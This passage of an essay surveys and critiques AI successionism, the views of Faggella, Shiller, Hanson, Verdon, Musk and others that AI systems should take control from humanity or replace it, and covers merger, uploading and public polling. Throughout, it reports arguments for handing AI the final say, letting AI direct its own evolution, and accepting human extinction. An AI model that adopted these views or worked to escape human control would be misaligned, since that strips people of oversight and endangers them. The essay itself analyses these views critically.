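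Musk is not a neutral witness, since he later became one of Google's competitors. Even if his account is exact, Page could have rejected favouritism towards humans and still wanted them to live, just as someone can oppose racism without wanting any race to disappear. He could also have wanted digital minds to be free without wanting people to die, and "digital minds" could include uploaded people as well as AI systems. Page clearly did not want to guarantee that humans would stay in charge, but neither account shows what he thought should happen to them.

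The same interview helps to explain Musk's "biological bootloader" post of October 2026. He still expects machines to have millions of times more intelligence than all living brains combined. But he told Tablet that this is no reason for humanity to die out, and that people who want that should start with themselves. He wants humans to remain as a last safeguard, even if technology makes them much cleverer, because nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is, whereas people are at least good at surviving on Earth.

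Musk's favourite future is the one in Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, where people live long, pleasant lives while immensely capable AI systems called Minds run their civilisation and make most of the important decisions. Musk therefore rejects human extinction, and Gary Marcus was wrong if he thought the October post showed otherwise. But Musk is prepared to give up much of humanity's control, and the future he favours is close to the scenario in which humans live comfortably and decide nothing.

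Supporters of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, say less about what becomes of people. The physicist Guillaume Verdon started the movement in 2022 under the name Based Beff Jezos. According to Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), he describes it as a "meta-religion" with faith in the universe's drive towards ever more intelligent systems. On this view, the best thing people can do is build advanced AI as fast as possible, even if that harms humanity. Verdon writes that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

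Someone can have no allegiance to biology without opposing it. In the movement's founding notes, Verdon and a fellow enthusiast predict that intelligence and consciousness will have to move to non-biological hardware to spread to the stars. Both uploaded people and AI systems could make that journey. Verdon clearly welcomes a future that machines might dominate, but it is unclear from his slogans whether any of the minds in it would once have been human.

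His admirers' aims are even harder to infer. Vox reports that the investor Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", while Garry Tan, who runs the start-up programme Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company. They may share Verdon's indifference to biology, or they may just like fast technical progress and dislike regulation, which is what many people in the industry mean by the label.

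### Faggella's Worthy Successor

Daniel Faggella, who studies the AI market, states his goal more clearly than Page or Verdon. As Torres reports, he defines a Worthy Successor as a being beyond humanity, so capable and morally valuable that "you would gladly prefer" that it, rather than people, run the government and decide where life goes next. He holds that creating one should be the great, and ultimately the only, moral aim of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people in all areas. In June 2025 he held a symposium on the idea in a $30 million San Francisco mansion. A report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society quotes his invitation, which said the event was about "posthuman transition" and not about AGI that serves humanity forever as a tool.

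The definition is mainly about control, but Faggella also made an argument about experience to a New York audience in September 2025. He suggested that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and compared it to the flame of a torch that humanity is carrying. If AI could carry it much further, and have kinds of bliss and moral value that people cannot imagine, he thought people should let it. According to Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Faggella also speaks of "potentia", which Shapiro takes to mean something like the spark of life, and sees a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro once held this view but no longer does.

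Faggella also considers merger, but gives it a smaller place. In *Jeff Hawkins*, an episode about AI that would preserve knowledge after humanity, he describes his podcast as a search for the posthuman intelligences that deserve to steer the future. The podcast's general description mentions both AGI and "man-machine merger". In Koetsier's *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, Faggella explains a chart of the futures that different people prefer, which includes combinations of human and machine. At one end he puts a "preservation" camp, whose members would forbid both brain-computer interfaces and powerful AI because either might lead beyond humanity.

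Merger and AGI both take people beyond the preservation camp's limit, but Faggella's definition does not require a Worthy Successor to have any human part. If a machine built from scratch were more capable and more valuable than a merged person, he would have to prefer the machine. His view is therefore a version of outright replacement, though merger may happen along the way.

The word "gladly" suggests that he wants people to agree to the change. But the "you" in his definition is one person, and the successor would govern everyone else too. The definition does not specify how many people have to be glad. A few hundred people at two symposiums might be glad to see the successor take power while most of humanity was appalled.

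Some people would give AI systems control without wanting humans to disappear. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, uses "handoverism" for the belief that humans should give an all-powerful AI the final say over humanity's future. He cites Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of people working on AI safety support this. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has rejected the idea, though Williams doubts his sincerity. Even if Teslo's estimate is right, it covers only support for AI control, and many of those people probably hope that AI will keep humans alive, healthy and free in their daily lives.

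### Guests with different futures in mind

Guests at Faggella's invitation-only event at the New York Academy of Sciences disagreed widely about what succession means. Vox reports that they included employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and people from think tanks that help shape US policy on AI. When the former congressman Brad Carson said he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing, Faggella told him this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree.

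Samuel also described two guests she met over drinks after the keynotes, whom she could not quote by name. A biologist was excited about merging people with AI. He wanted AI to work out how to do it, after which people should "take it off the leash" and let it direct its own evolution and therefore ours. In his view, only a select group would make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company thought merger was unnecessary. He said he was okay "on the cosmic level" with no humans surviving, because developers had trained AI on human writing and so the human spirit would live on in some sense.

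The two men agree that most people now alive may have no place in the future, but they disagree about almost everything else. Under the biologist's plan, some human beings would live on with machine parts, though they would no longer direct their own development. Under the researcher's plan, nobody would live on, and only culture would continue. A language model does inherit a great deal from human writing. But a library also contains much of the human spirit, and few people would be content to leave behind a library with nobody to read it. The researcher's consolation therefore depends on AI systems being able to experience what they inherit, or at least care about it.

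Other guests called themselves transhumanists or posthumanists. Posthumanists want descendants that leave humanity behind altogether. Not everyone accepted the label "AI successionist". Samuel spoke to a few of the couple of dozen people who went for drinks, so her account cannot show how common each view is. But "supporters of human extinction" accurately describes only some of the audience.

In another second-hand account, quoted by Torres, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier says he has met many people in AI who believe it would be good to wipe out humanity. He says some of them avoid having a "bio baby" because it might attach them to the biological world. Lanier doesn't name them, so readers can't check what they mean or whether they would say the same in public.

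### Shiller's argument from resources

The philosopher Derek Shiller argues for outright replacement in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, published in the journal *Bioethics*. He holds that humanity should arrange its own extinction once it can create artificial beings that live much better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently.

Shiller starts from two assumptions. The first is that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, love and an appreciation of mathematics. The second is that it will be fairly easy to leave out human failings, such as cruelty, prejudice and the decay that comes with age. He admits that the assumption about consciousness is controversial and says that he can't properly defend it in the paper.

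Shiller then asks what people owe to future generations. Most people think it wrong to enrich ourselves slightly by doing them great harm, for example by warming the climate. This holds even though a different policy would lead to different people being born, so nobody in the warmer future would be worse off than they would otherwise have been. Shiller argues that if we should avoid making future lives much worse for a small gain, we should also make them much better when that takes only a small sacrifice. He thinks it is hard to justify treating the two cases differently, because when our choices determine who will exist, we can't raise or lower the welfare of particular future people and can only choose between groups who would be better or worse off.

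The remaining steps of the argument concern resources. Land, energy and materials are finite, and those that support a human being could support something else instead. If artificial beings would live better and need less, the kind choice is for our children to be artificial. To see how these two advantages combine, suppose there are 100 units of resources and that a number can measure how good a life is.

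| Who lives | Resources for each life | Quality of each life | Number of lives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans as they are | 10 | 60 | 10 | 600 |
| Perfected humans | 10 | 90 | 10 | 900 |
| Artificial beings | 1 | 90 | 100 | 9,000 |

Shiller's artificial beings do 15 times as well as present-day humans, a factor of 1.5 from having better lives and a factor of ten from using fewer resources. He uses this breakdown to answer critics who would rather enhance humans than replace them. He doubts that medicine could remove every human failing, because human bodies and brains weren't designed for easy repair. Even if it could, human bodies would still need food and space.

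That answer works only if more good lives are better than fewer. Someone who cares only about how good each life is would see no difference between the last two rows. Uploading also poses a problem for the answer. If uploads needed as few resources as artificial beings and kept every human failing, 100 of them would still have a total of 6,000, two-thirds of what artificial beings would achieve. The argument from resources is therefore a much stronger case for replacing human bodies than for replacing human minds, because minds that began as human could achieve most of the gain in the example, provided that uploading worked and the uploads were conscious.

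Shiller's proposal is milder than its title suggests. He rules out force, does not ask anyone to commit suicide, and does not want to stop anyone from having babies. Each generation could be smaller than the last, or a generation could have artificial children instead of biological ones. The last humans would have the company of their artificial heirs. If diversity turned out to be valuable, small communities of humans could remain. Shiller leaves open whether supporting replacement is a moral duty or merely the decent thing to do.

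These concessions make it uncertain whether humanity would die out. The species would continue as long as some people wanted children and nobody stopped them, and their descendants would compete with the artificial beings for land and energy. Shiller could then accept that humans would live on, or give up his promise not to interfere. Nothing in the paper suggests that he would interfere.

Shiller doesn't predict that people will follow his advice. He also says that readers may take the argument as a reductio, that is, as a reason to reject one of its assumptions if they find the conclusion absurd. But he presents it as more than an exercise. He thinks a fear of being replaced may be selfish, and he ends by hoping that people will "have the grace to step out of the way".

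### People who fit the label badly

In 2025 Torres called the views of Thiel, Altman, Faggella and Yudkowsky forms of "pro-extinctionism" because they all involve some kind of successor to the present species. By October 2026 Torres was urging journalists not to confuse people who want to become posthuman with AI successionists, and put Altman and Yudkowsky in the first group. This distinction is an improvement, but "pro-extinctionist" still covers people who have never said they want anyone to die out.

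Peter Thiel clearly favors becoming posthuman. He hesitated over whether the human race should endure just after his conversation with Ross Douthat had turned to people who see AI as a way to create a successor species or to join mind and machine. Since he wants people to transform their bodies and would not give up his own for a computer program, he endorses only enhancement among the four futures. Torres also sees no sign that he wants autonomous AI systems to replace people.

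One remark by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky seems to endorse replacement, but only under two conditions. Torres quotes him as saying that he would ultimately trade all of humanity for godlike superintelligences that care about each other and have fun, if that were "the only way, and a reliable way" to bring them about.

Yudkowsky does not believe that either condition holds. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that AI companies cannot control which goals their systems develop, and that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone in pursuit of goals that no human would value. They call for an international ban on building it. Yudkowsky would accept succession if both conditions were met, but he does not advocate it and has spent years trying to prevent it.

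The remark still shows that he thinks minds with good experiences could in principle be worth more than humanity's survival, which is an experiential successionist's view of what matters. According to Torres, he also once wondered aloud whether people might be "kind of too sad in some ways" to be worth continuing as they are. People who think nothing could justify giving up humanity's survival have reason to disagree with him, even if they support the same ban.

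The philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça want artificial successors only as insurance against human extinction, which they treat as a tragedy in their 2024 article *Human Extinction and AI*. If a catastrophe were about to kill everyone, they think leaving behind artificial beings that could carry on something of what humans value would be better than leaving nothing. In the terms used by extinction theorists, they want to prevent final extinction when terminal extinction is unavoidable. Supporters of outright replacement, by contrast, would build successors to take the place of people who could have lived.

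In a published reply, another philosopher worries that a plan of this kind may lead people to accept extinction too readily, when they should concentrate on preventing it. Money and talent spent on successors could have gone into preventing pandemics, for example. But people buy life insurance without becoming careless about their lives, so the strength of this objection depends on how much the plan would cost and whether it would distract anyone. The plan might also cause the disaster it is meant to insure against, because an AI able to run a civilisation alone is the sort that could take one over.

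The same philosopher considers what such a future would be worth if the successors were not conscious. Someone who thinks that knowledge or beauty matters even when nobody experiences it might still think the insurance worthwhile.

### How the statements compare

The first eight rows of the table cover people who welcome or accept some form of succession. The last four cover people whom critics often mention alongside them, or whose views are easy to confuse with theirs.

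| Who | Which future | Predicts or approves | Control or experience | Living people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton | Outright replacement, or merger and enhancement | Both | Mainly control | Change should be voluntary |
| Moravec | Outright replacement, with uploading for those who want it | Both | Mainly control | A comfortable retirement, then they fade away |
| Page, as others report | Digital minds, perhaps of several kinds | Approves | Control | Unknown |
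| Faggella | Outright replacement, with merger on the way | Approves | Both | Ideally they are glad to hand over |
| Verdon | Anything that spreads intelligence | Both | Unclear | They may bear the cost |
| Shiller | Outright replacement | Approves, given his assumptions | Experience | They live out their lives and may have children |
| Biologist in New York | Merger for a few | Both | Control | Many are left behind |
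| AI researcher in New York | Outright replacement | Accepts it | Neither; culture lives on | Perhaps none survive |
| Musk | AI far abler than people, who remain | Predicts the first, wants the second | Control | They survive and flourish |
| Thiel | Enhancement | Approves | Neither | They change themselves and keep their bodies |
| Yudkowsky | Outright replacement, in a hypothetical case only | Opposes building such AI | Experience | They should survive |
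| Lavazza and Vilaça | AI successors after an unavoidable extinction | Approve, as insurance | Unclear | They should survive if at all possible |

Of the eight who welcome or accept succession, Faggella, Shiller and the AI researcher endorse outright replacement or are content with it. Sutton, Moravec and the biologist have a mixture in mind; the biologist's plan combines merger for a few with a much worse prospect for everyone else. Page and Verdon leave it unclear. Faggella would move to the mixed group if he came to insist that a Worthy Successor must include merged people. Sutton would move to the replacement group if his remark about human DNA reflected his considered view better than his wish for voluntary change does.

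## Whether accepting changed humans means accepting replacement

Most people, including most opponents of AI succession, expect humans in the distant future to be very different from people today and don't regard that as a catastrophe. Supporters of succession can argue that if strange human descendants are acceptable, strange artificial ones should be too. Émile Torres argues in the opposite direction that merger, uploading and radical enhancement would all replace *Homo sapiens*, just as AI systems would, so anyone who objects to outright replacement should object to all three. If either argument succeeds, nobody can consistently welcome changed humans while rejecting replacement by AI.

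### The argument from alien descendants

Robin Hanson, author of *The Age of Em*, has defended the first argument for years. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he argues that future AI systems are "literally our descendants". He uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of a person code for the behaviour of that person and their descendants. For billions of years these were mostly DNA, but he thinks that in humans most have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. Developers are now giving AI systems human culture, including laughter, friendship, art, law and democracy. These systems will tend to pass it on to the systems they help to build, and so will carry our genes in Hanson's sense. Because natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants, even very different ones, he calls fighting our AI descendants "a huge evolutionary mistake".

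Hanson compares AI to the settlement of space. Suppose somebody wanted to ban people from leaving Earth because people in space would eventually outnumber those on Earth and might kill them. Hanson thinks this would be confused, because no space people exist yet to fear as a rival group, and both groups would be our descendants.

His definition of a descendant is too broad to support his conclusion. Rome took over much of Greek religion, art and philosophy and passed it on to the rest of Europe, so by this definition the Romans were descendants of the Greeks. Having such descendants did not help the people of Corinth in 146 BC, when a Roman army killed the men and sold the women and children. Natural selection also doesn't determine what people should want. Couples who use contraception are not making a mistake, even if they have fewer descendants as a result. And if the first space settlers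 planned to drop rocks on Earth, people on Earth would have good reason to stop them, even if the settlers were their own descendants.

Hanson also has an argument that doesn't depend on the definition. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he argues that human descendants won't share our values either. He assumes that culture can change people a great deal, that cultures have changed at about the same pace as technology and the economy, and that this pace will increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times today's pace, someone who lived another 40 years would see as much change as 2,000 years would otherwise bring. We would then live alongside descendants whose values were alien to us and who were more powerful than us. In a debate that Lantz reports in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Hanson gave the example of foragers who became farmers and took on farmers' values.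 As people grew richer, they partly returned to forager values, so many now accept hierarchy and obedience at work but prefer travel, art and democracy outside it.

In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) used the same point against the warnings of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He paraphrases them as arguing that nobody can tell from how a mind was trained what it will want once it is far more powerful, that most of the things it could want would lead it to kill us, and that it probably wouldn't even be happy afterwards. Hanson objects that this argument would apply to any descendants whom selection or training had changed, so if it were sound, people would have to fear their great-grandchildren as much as they fear AI.

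A reader who commented on an essay against successionism reported feeling no more attached to a human civilisation 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of posthuman AI. The reader did not expect either to be closer than the other to present values in the ways that matter, and did not think of either as "us".

### Why AI heirs are still different

The reader's indifference may be sincere, but it concerns people who will live around the year 12,000, about 400 generations from now. If AI replaced humanity this century, nearly all the generations in between would never exist, beginning with the grandchildren of people now alive. Someone who doesn't care who owns their house in 300 years can still object to a stranger moving in tonight. The reader also wanted to go on living, and unlike humans in the year 12,000, AI systems built in the next few decades could prevent that.

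This reply works less well against Hanson, because he expects the alien humans to arrive while people now living are still alive. He lists three differences between this future and one in which a single AI suddenly takes over. The AI would be made of metal and mathematics rather than produced by sex and parenting, it would change much faster, and it would be less likely to respect the property of obsolete humans. He doubts that the material matters much. But a commenter on his essay points out that he does not list the death of all humans as a difference. His remark about property comes closest, since he hopes that older minds might retire and live off their investments, though he admits that this is far from assured even if the descendants are human. Still, the difference between retirement and death is surely the most important one to the people concerned.

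Even if fast-changing humans were as dangerous as AI, it would not follow that AI was safe enough. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, Carlsmith grants for the sake of argument that human values will drift until the future would look worthless to us even if we fully understood it. Anyone who cares about the future then has a reason to be more careful about how humans change, but no reason to be less careful about AI.

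Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks failed to make us more like them. Carlsmith answers that nearly all beings are glad of whatever process gave them their values. Even creatures who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad that nobody had prevented them from existing. A more informative question is whether the Greeks would have approved of the change if they had understood it. If someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. Some changes in values would pass this test and others would fail, whether the later minds were human or artificial. Carlsmith shares some of Hanson's discomfort about controlling what future people will value, and thinks Hanson is right to raise it.

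Hanson doesn't see why the speed of change should matter in itself. He would measure time by the events that the most important creatures experience, so if an AI society lived through a thousand years' worth of history in one year, he would count that year as a thousand. But people alive today matter too, and they cannot speed up. They need about twenty years to raise a child and often several to change a law. When change is slow, they can see where it is going and object while there is still time to undo it.

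Slow change also gives each generation a say in the next. One reply to Hanson compares values to an engine, which someone who understands engines can improve but a series of random design changes will ruin. On this view, good things last because people who enjoy life deliberately bring up others who will enjoy it. Hanson asked in return whether such informed changes are any easier to make in human descendants than in AI. They may not be easier for culture, since parents have never had much control over what their grandchildren believe. But nobody has to design human children to feel pain, grow attached to whoever looks after them, or laugh before they can talk. Readers still understand why the hero of the *Epic of Gilgamesh* grieves for his friend, though parts of the poem are nearly 4,000 years old.

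AI developers would have to produce something equivalent on purpose, and they cannot yet reliably check whether they have succeeded. Hanson expects AI systems to think and act roughly like humans because people will design them for human jobs. Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to conclude from this that they will have humanlike values. An AI system could do a human job without having human values, just as an actor can play a role without sharing the character's opinions. Carlsmith also doubts that laws against murder and theft would still protect people once AI systems held most of the physical power.

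A comment under Carlsmith's essay defends Hanson by arguing that AI systems might never unite against people. Clever people could probably defeat everyone else if they joined forces, but they don't try because they have no common cause. This is a good reason to think a coordinated massacre is less likely. It is less reassuring if thousands of AI-run businesses each bid for farmland, since they could price people out of it without coordinating.

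Hanson's argument succeeds against anyone who objects to AI only because its values would be strange. Such a person should be just as worried about enhanced humans who had lost the capacity for grief. Most people have other objections, about who dies, how fast change comes and who gets to choose.

### Torres's charge against changed humans

Torres accuses people who want to create posthumans of using two "linguistic tricks" to appear opposed to extinction. One is to define "humanity" so that it includes posthuman successors. The other is to speak of preventing extinction when they mean only final extinction, in which humans die out and leave no successors. The public then thinks the speaker is promising to protect human beings, even though the speaker would be content for every human to die after building a replacement.

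The charge of ambiguity is fair. Philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord state their definitions openly, but few people who hear an appeal to prevent human extinction will look them up. Anyone who makes such an appeal could avoid the ambiguity by saying whether the people now alive, and their children, are supposed to survive.

The more serious charge is that merger and uploading are themselves forms of replacement. In May 2026 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to elevate people, "not entities to replace them". Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, contrasts this with Altman's earlier hopes of merging with AI. Torres does not object to pacemakers, cochlear implants or electrodes that ease Parkinson's disease, because they improve people as people. But Torres argues that the merge Altman wants would turn people into something else, and regards that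 as replacement.

Altman's statements are consistent if a merged person is still a person. Torres disputes this mostly by appealing to uploading, which Altman once called "the full-on-crazy version" of the merge. Uploads would have no bodies and could share memories at will, so Torres would class them as a new species. There are good reasons to doubt that anyone survives being uploaded, but they don't apply to someone with a device attached to their living brain. Torres also argues that the merge has already begun, and gives the example of a class of 350 students, two-thirds of whom said they knew a classmate who had used a chatbot to produce an entire assignment. Those students may be losing the habit of thinking for themselves, which is concerning. But if they are already merging with AI, people can merge a good deal without dying or leaving the species.

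Torres and Hanson both treat a changed human and an AI system as successors of the same general kind, but they disagree about whether to welcome them. Torres observes that if people and language models were basically the same kind of thing, replacing humanity with AI would be like one generation replacing another. Torres attributes this view to Altman and finds it alarming, whereas Hanson defends something very close to it.

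### Whether old forms of life must disappear

In *The penalty of Adams*, the astronomer Ćirković (2026) defends transhumanism against two other critics, Adam Kirsch and Adam Becker. Kirsch's book *The Revolt Against Humanity* pairs transhumanists with radical environmentalists who think the Earth would be better off without people, on the grounds that both look forward to a world without us. Ćirković considers this a false symmetry, because these environmentalists want humanity to end without a successor, while transhumanists want to preserve human achievements and add to them. Extinction also prevents any further choice, whereas people who had enhanced themselves could still change their minds.

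Ćirković adds that new forms of life need not wipe out old ones. Bacteria still flourish some two billion years after more complex cells evolved, and birds have done well alongside mammals. He says most transhumanists do not regard the extinction of ordinary humans as necessary, unavoidable or desirable. If he is right, Torres is wrong to treat a wish for something new as a wish to end what already exists.

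These examples show that old and new forms can coexist, but not that they usually will. Bacteria survive partly because they can live inside larger creatures and in places where complex cells cannot. Ordinary humans and posthumans, however, might want the same land and electricity. The closest precedents are probably the other human species, such as the Neanderthals, all of which are extinct.

Part of Ćirković's defence also gives Torres's charge some support. He thinks "disappear" should mean vanishing without trace, not being transformed into a posthuman form that keeps all human values and knowledge. That is reasonable if every person goes through the change willingly and survives it. But if posthumans killed every human and kept their values and knowledge, humanity would still not have disappeared by this definition. Ćirković also quotes with approval Hanson's claim that AI systems are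 our descendants, so his defence of changed humans becomes a defence of AI heirs as well. He would still have a good reply to Torres without the definition or the quotation, because people can want posthumans to exist without wanting them to replace anyone.

### Offering a change and imposing one

Torres treats every attempt to create posthumans as an attempt to end *Homo sapiens*, which overlooks the difference between offering people a change and imposing it on them. The same difference matters in surgery, where an operation that is legal with the patient's consent is a crime without it. If some people turned themselves into posthumans and the rest lived on undisturbed, the species would survive.

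People can decline new technology and still do well. The Amish avoid most modern machines, have large families and double in number about every twenty years. But they depend on their neighbours' restraint and wouldn't last long among people who ignored property law. The United States protects their farms like anyone else's, and in 1972 its Supreme Court allowed them to take their children out of school after the eighth grade.

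Torres's charge therefore holds if those who decline cannot survive, and Ray Kurzweil seems to expect that they won't. Torres quotes his prediction that people who don't upgrade themselves "won't be around for very long to influence the debate". Altman was less definite. By Torres's account, he thought merging was humanity's best chance of survival, because a conflict between people and AI could end with either side enslaved. On that view, refusing to merge would be dangerous but not certainly fatal. Even without violence, competitive pressure could make refusal ruinous. Kurzweil may regret the outcome he predicts, but people who bring about a change can hardly call it an offer if they expect it to destroy those who decline.

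Torres also predicts that the billionaires who control the technology would never let the masses join them. People too poor to merge would then lose their place to those who had merged, without ever being offered the choice. Torres is more confident than the evidence allows, because many technologies that began as luxuries, such as mobile phones, became cheap. The prediction is still a good reason to ask supporters of merger who would pay for it.

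Supporters could answer most of the charge by explaining how people who refused would keep their land, income and votes, but they would also have to explain what would happen to those people's children. An enhanced society might come to see having an unenhanced child as a kind of abuse, much as people now see refusing a child a simple cure. If it then banned such births, ordinary humanity would end when the last refuser died, even if every refuser had lived comfortably.

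### Defending one succession and excusing another

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (October 2025), Jan Kulveit accused successionists of a motte-and-bailey argument, a term coined by the philosopher Nicholas Shackel. In such an argument, a speaker makes an ambitious claim, retreats to a modest one when somebody objects, and later returns to the ambitious one as if it had survived the objection. The successionists' modest claim, according to Kulveit, is that some form of succession may happen one day and may even be good, while their ambitious claim is that the forms likely to happen if nobody prevents them are good.

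The modest claim, that humanity might decide after centuries of reflection to hand over to minds it knew and loved, is hard to deny. Kulveit allows for that, but thinks people should first become much wiser, individually and together. The ambitious claim concerns systems that competing companies are building now, with methods they only partly understand, for a public that has not agreed to be succeeded. Evidence for the modest claim does not support the ambitious one.

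Kulveit does not show that any particular person has moved between the two claims. Chin and colleagues point out only that successionists who explicitly oppose human torment and destruction are still open to replacement by digital species. Hanson does move from the general point that descendants always change to the practical conclusion that people should not hold back present AI. He supports that step by arguing that AI systems are picking up human values and that a sudden takeover is unlikely. He also wrote in 2023 that AI was at least decades from being able to replace people at most job tasks, an estimate that already looks much too slow. Because he gives these reasons, his argument is not a motte-and-bailey, but his conclusion depends on them and gets little support from the general point.

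Richard Ngo, who wrote *The Gentle Romance*, objected to Kulveit's essay as a whole. Most of the essay explains how successionism might spread by relieving people's distress about AI, and Ngo thinks it is bad form to analyse opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. He would have preferred three essays: a neutral one on how systems of ideas spread, one refuting successionism, and then one on why people believe it. He added that someone could write a similar essay about people who worry about AI safety, who also have emotional reasons for their beliefs and see a heroic role for themselves.

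Kulveit replied that he had similar concerns about the movement that predicts AI doom, and had notes for an essay on it. He also said that readers tend to miss the point of an abstract account without a case, though he accepted that he could have used several cases instead of one. Ngo is right about the order, because explaining why people hold a belief is useful mainly once there is reason to think the belief false. But his objection does not affect the motte-and-bailey charge, which is about whether one claim supports another. Kulveit put that charge in an appendix with his other direct arguments, and it would have been better at the beginning.

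### Two grounds for refusing replacement

Many people would refuse to let humanity be replaced outright, even by kinder and happier beings. They could have different reasons for refusing, and some of those reasons would also commit them to refusing uploads and merged people.

One ground for opposing replacement is a preference for one's own kind. An opponent of successionism concedes that a theory on which only biological humans have value would be hard to defend, but does not think a theory is needed. People love their own families more than strangers with the same qualities, and would not agree to have them sterilised or killed to make room for cleverer, happier people. They may feel the same about humanity. This preference need not involve contempt for anyone else, just as a mother who refuses to exchange her son for a better-behaved boy does not think badly of that boy.

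Critics can object that evolution has also given people a taste for hurting their enemies, which decent people try to suppress. A defender can answer that cruelty conflicts with nearly everything else people care about, while love of one's own kind mostly doesn't. That love could conflict with other aims, though, if protecting humans left no room for AI systems capable of happiness. Preferring one's own kind gives people a good reason to refuse to be replaced, but it doesn't justify mistreating other minds.

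The same opponent would accept very gradual improvement if each generation endorsed it and came from the one before. Editing oneself gene by gene into one's own distant descendant might be acceptable too, given serious reflection at every step. Uploading one's family and letting them evolve inside a computer might also be acceptable, if the uploads were faithful and every generation in between lived a full life. This objection allows merged and uploaded people as long as they are one's own. Its weakness is that who counts as "one's own" depends on the speaker. Richard Sutton thinks people can choose to regard AI systems as kin, and someone who did so could not reject them for this reason.

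The other ground is an argument against abstract definitions of value, illustrated by a story about a forest. A stranger offers someone enjoying a walk there to replace the trees with plastic plants and drones that have more of everything a forest offers. The walker prefers real plants because they grow, smell good, rustle in the wind and have insects living in them. The stranger promises more of all that too, and calls the walker backward for hesitating. But nobody could list everything that makes the forest good, so a replacement built from any list would probably leave something out.

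Successionists face the same difficulty when they say what a successor should have more of. Some choose complexity. One standard measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that can produce a thing. A random string of digits scores highest because no program can produce it more briefly than by listing it, so by this measure the most valuable possible universe would be full of noise. Entropy is no better as a measure of value, since a thin cloud of gas has plenty of it. Love and happiness are much better candidates, but nobody can define them precisely enough to be sure that a machine built to maximise the definition would preserve what people care about.

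One critic of the story replied that people could improve a real forest. Loggers have cut down about 96% of the old redwood forests on the American West Coast, and disease has nearly wiped out the American chestnut. A forest with giant trees, walnuts, fireflies and no ticks might be better than most remaining forests. The critic is right, and would still keep some ordinary forests for variety. So the story is a warning against destroying something before anyone knows what was good about it, but it does not show that nothing could be better than humanity.

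The forest argument does not count against a faithful upload, which copies a person in detail, including whatever nobody has thought to list. The copy might lack experience, but that is a separate objection. A merger adds to a living person, so by this argument the danger is that the added parts displace something already there. The argument is strongest against artificial beings designed to score well on some measure of welfare. It is somewhat weaker against AI systems trained on human writing, because they learn from a vast record of human life rather than from a definition of welfare. But people never write down most of what they feel, so the record leaves it out.

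So someone can reject outright replacement on either ground and still accept some uploads and merged people. Neither ground supports Torres's rejection of all four futures or Hanson's acceptance of AI heirs.

### What the public and AI researchers have told pollsters

Pollsters have seldom asked people whether AI should replace humanity, but they have asked about changed humans. Much of the evidence comes from AIMS, a series of surveys of US adults. The *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* polled 1,232 people in late 2021. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports a poll of 1,099 people from May to July 2023, and *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* summarises results from 2023. The Pew Research Center asked 10,260 US adults about brain implants in November 2021. *Public Opinion on Being Human in 2035* (Imagining the Digital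 Future Center, 2025) reports a poll from Elon University. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes a question from a large 2023 survey of AI researchers.

| Statement or question | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "I support a global ban on the development of AI-enhanced humans" | US adults, 2021 and 2023 | 63% agreed, then 71% |
| The same, for "robot-human hybrids" | US adults, 2021 and 2023 | 65% agreed, then 72% |
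| The same, for "sentience in robots/AIs" | US adults, 2021 and 2023 | 58% agreed, then 70% |
| Uploading human minds to computers | US adults, 2023 | 59% opposed |
| Brain chips that would let people process information far faster | US adults, 2021 | 56% thought them bad for society, 13% good |
| How will interactions with language models change "the essence of being human" by 2035? | Elon University poll, 2025 | 9% mostly for the better, 25% mostly for the worse, 41% both equally, 5% little or no change, 20% don't know |
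| How likely is AI to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment"? | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |

These figures are worse for supporters of merger than one might expect. Americans were as willing to ban AI-enhanced humans as sentient AI, so many of them seem closer to Torres than to Altman on this question. But the wording probably made a difference. "Robot-human hybrids" suggests science fiction, and few respondents would have thought of a paralysed man who types with an implant. Pauketat and colleagues also counted people who only "somewhat" agreed and left out those with no opinion. If a fifth of the sample had no opinion, 71% of the rest would be only 57% of the whole sample.

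The researchers were asked how likely a disaster was, not whether they would welcome it, so their answers don't show support for replacement or indifference to it. The question also combined extinction with disempowerment, which are very different outcomes for the people involved. The mean is three times the median because a minority gave much higher figures. Estimates also depend heavily on who is answering. People who chose to attend a public event at Harvard about the risk gave an average of 50.5% before it started. When researchers in a different survey described their concerns in their own words, 9.9% mentioned misuse, 8.8% misinformation and 7.1% jobs, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. None of these surveys measures how many researchers would approve of AI taking humanity's place.

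Recent polling on control is a little more direct evidence. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that in August 2026, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI. Even among daily users, 48% were worried about it. People who want AI strictly regulated have not agreed to let it govern them.

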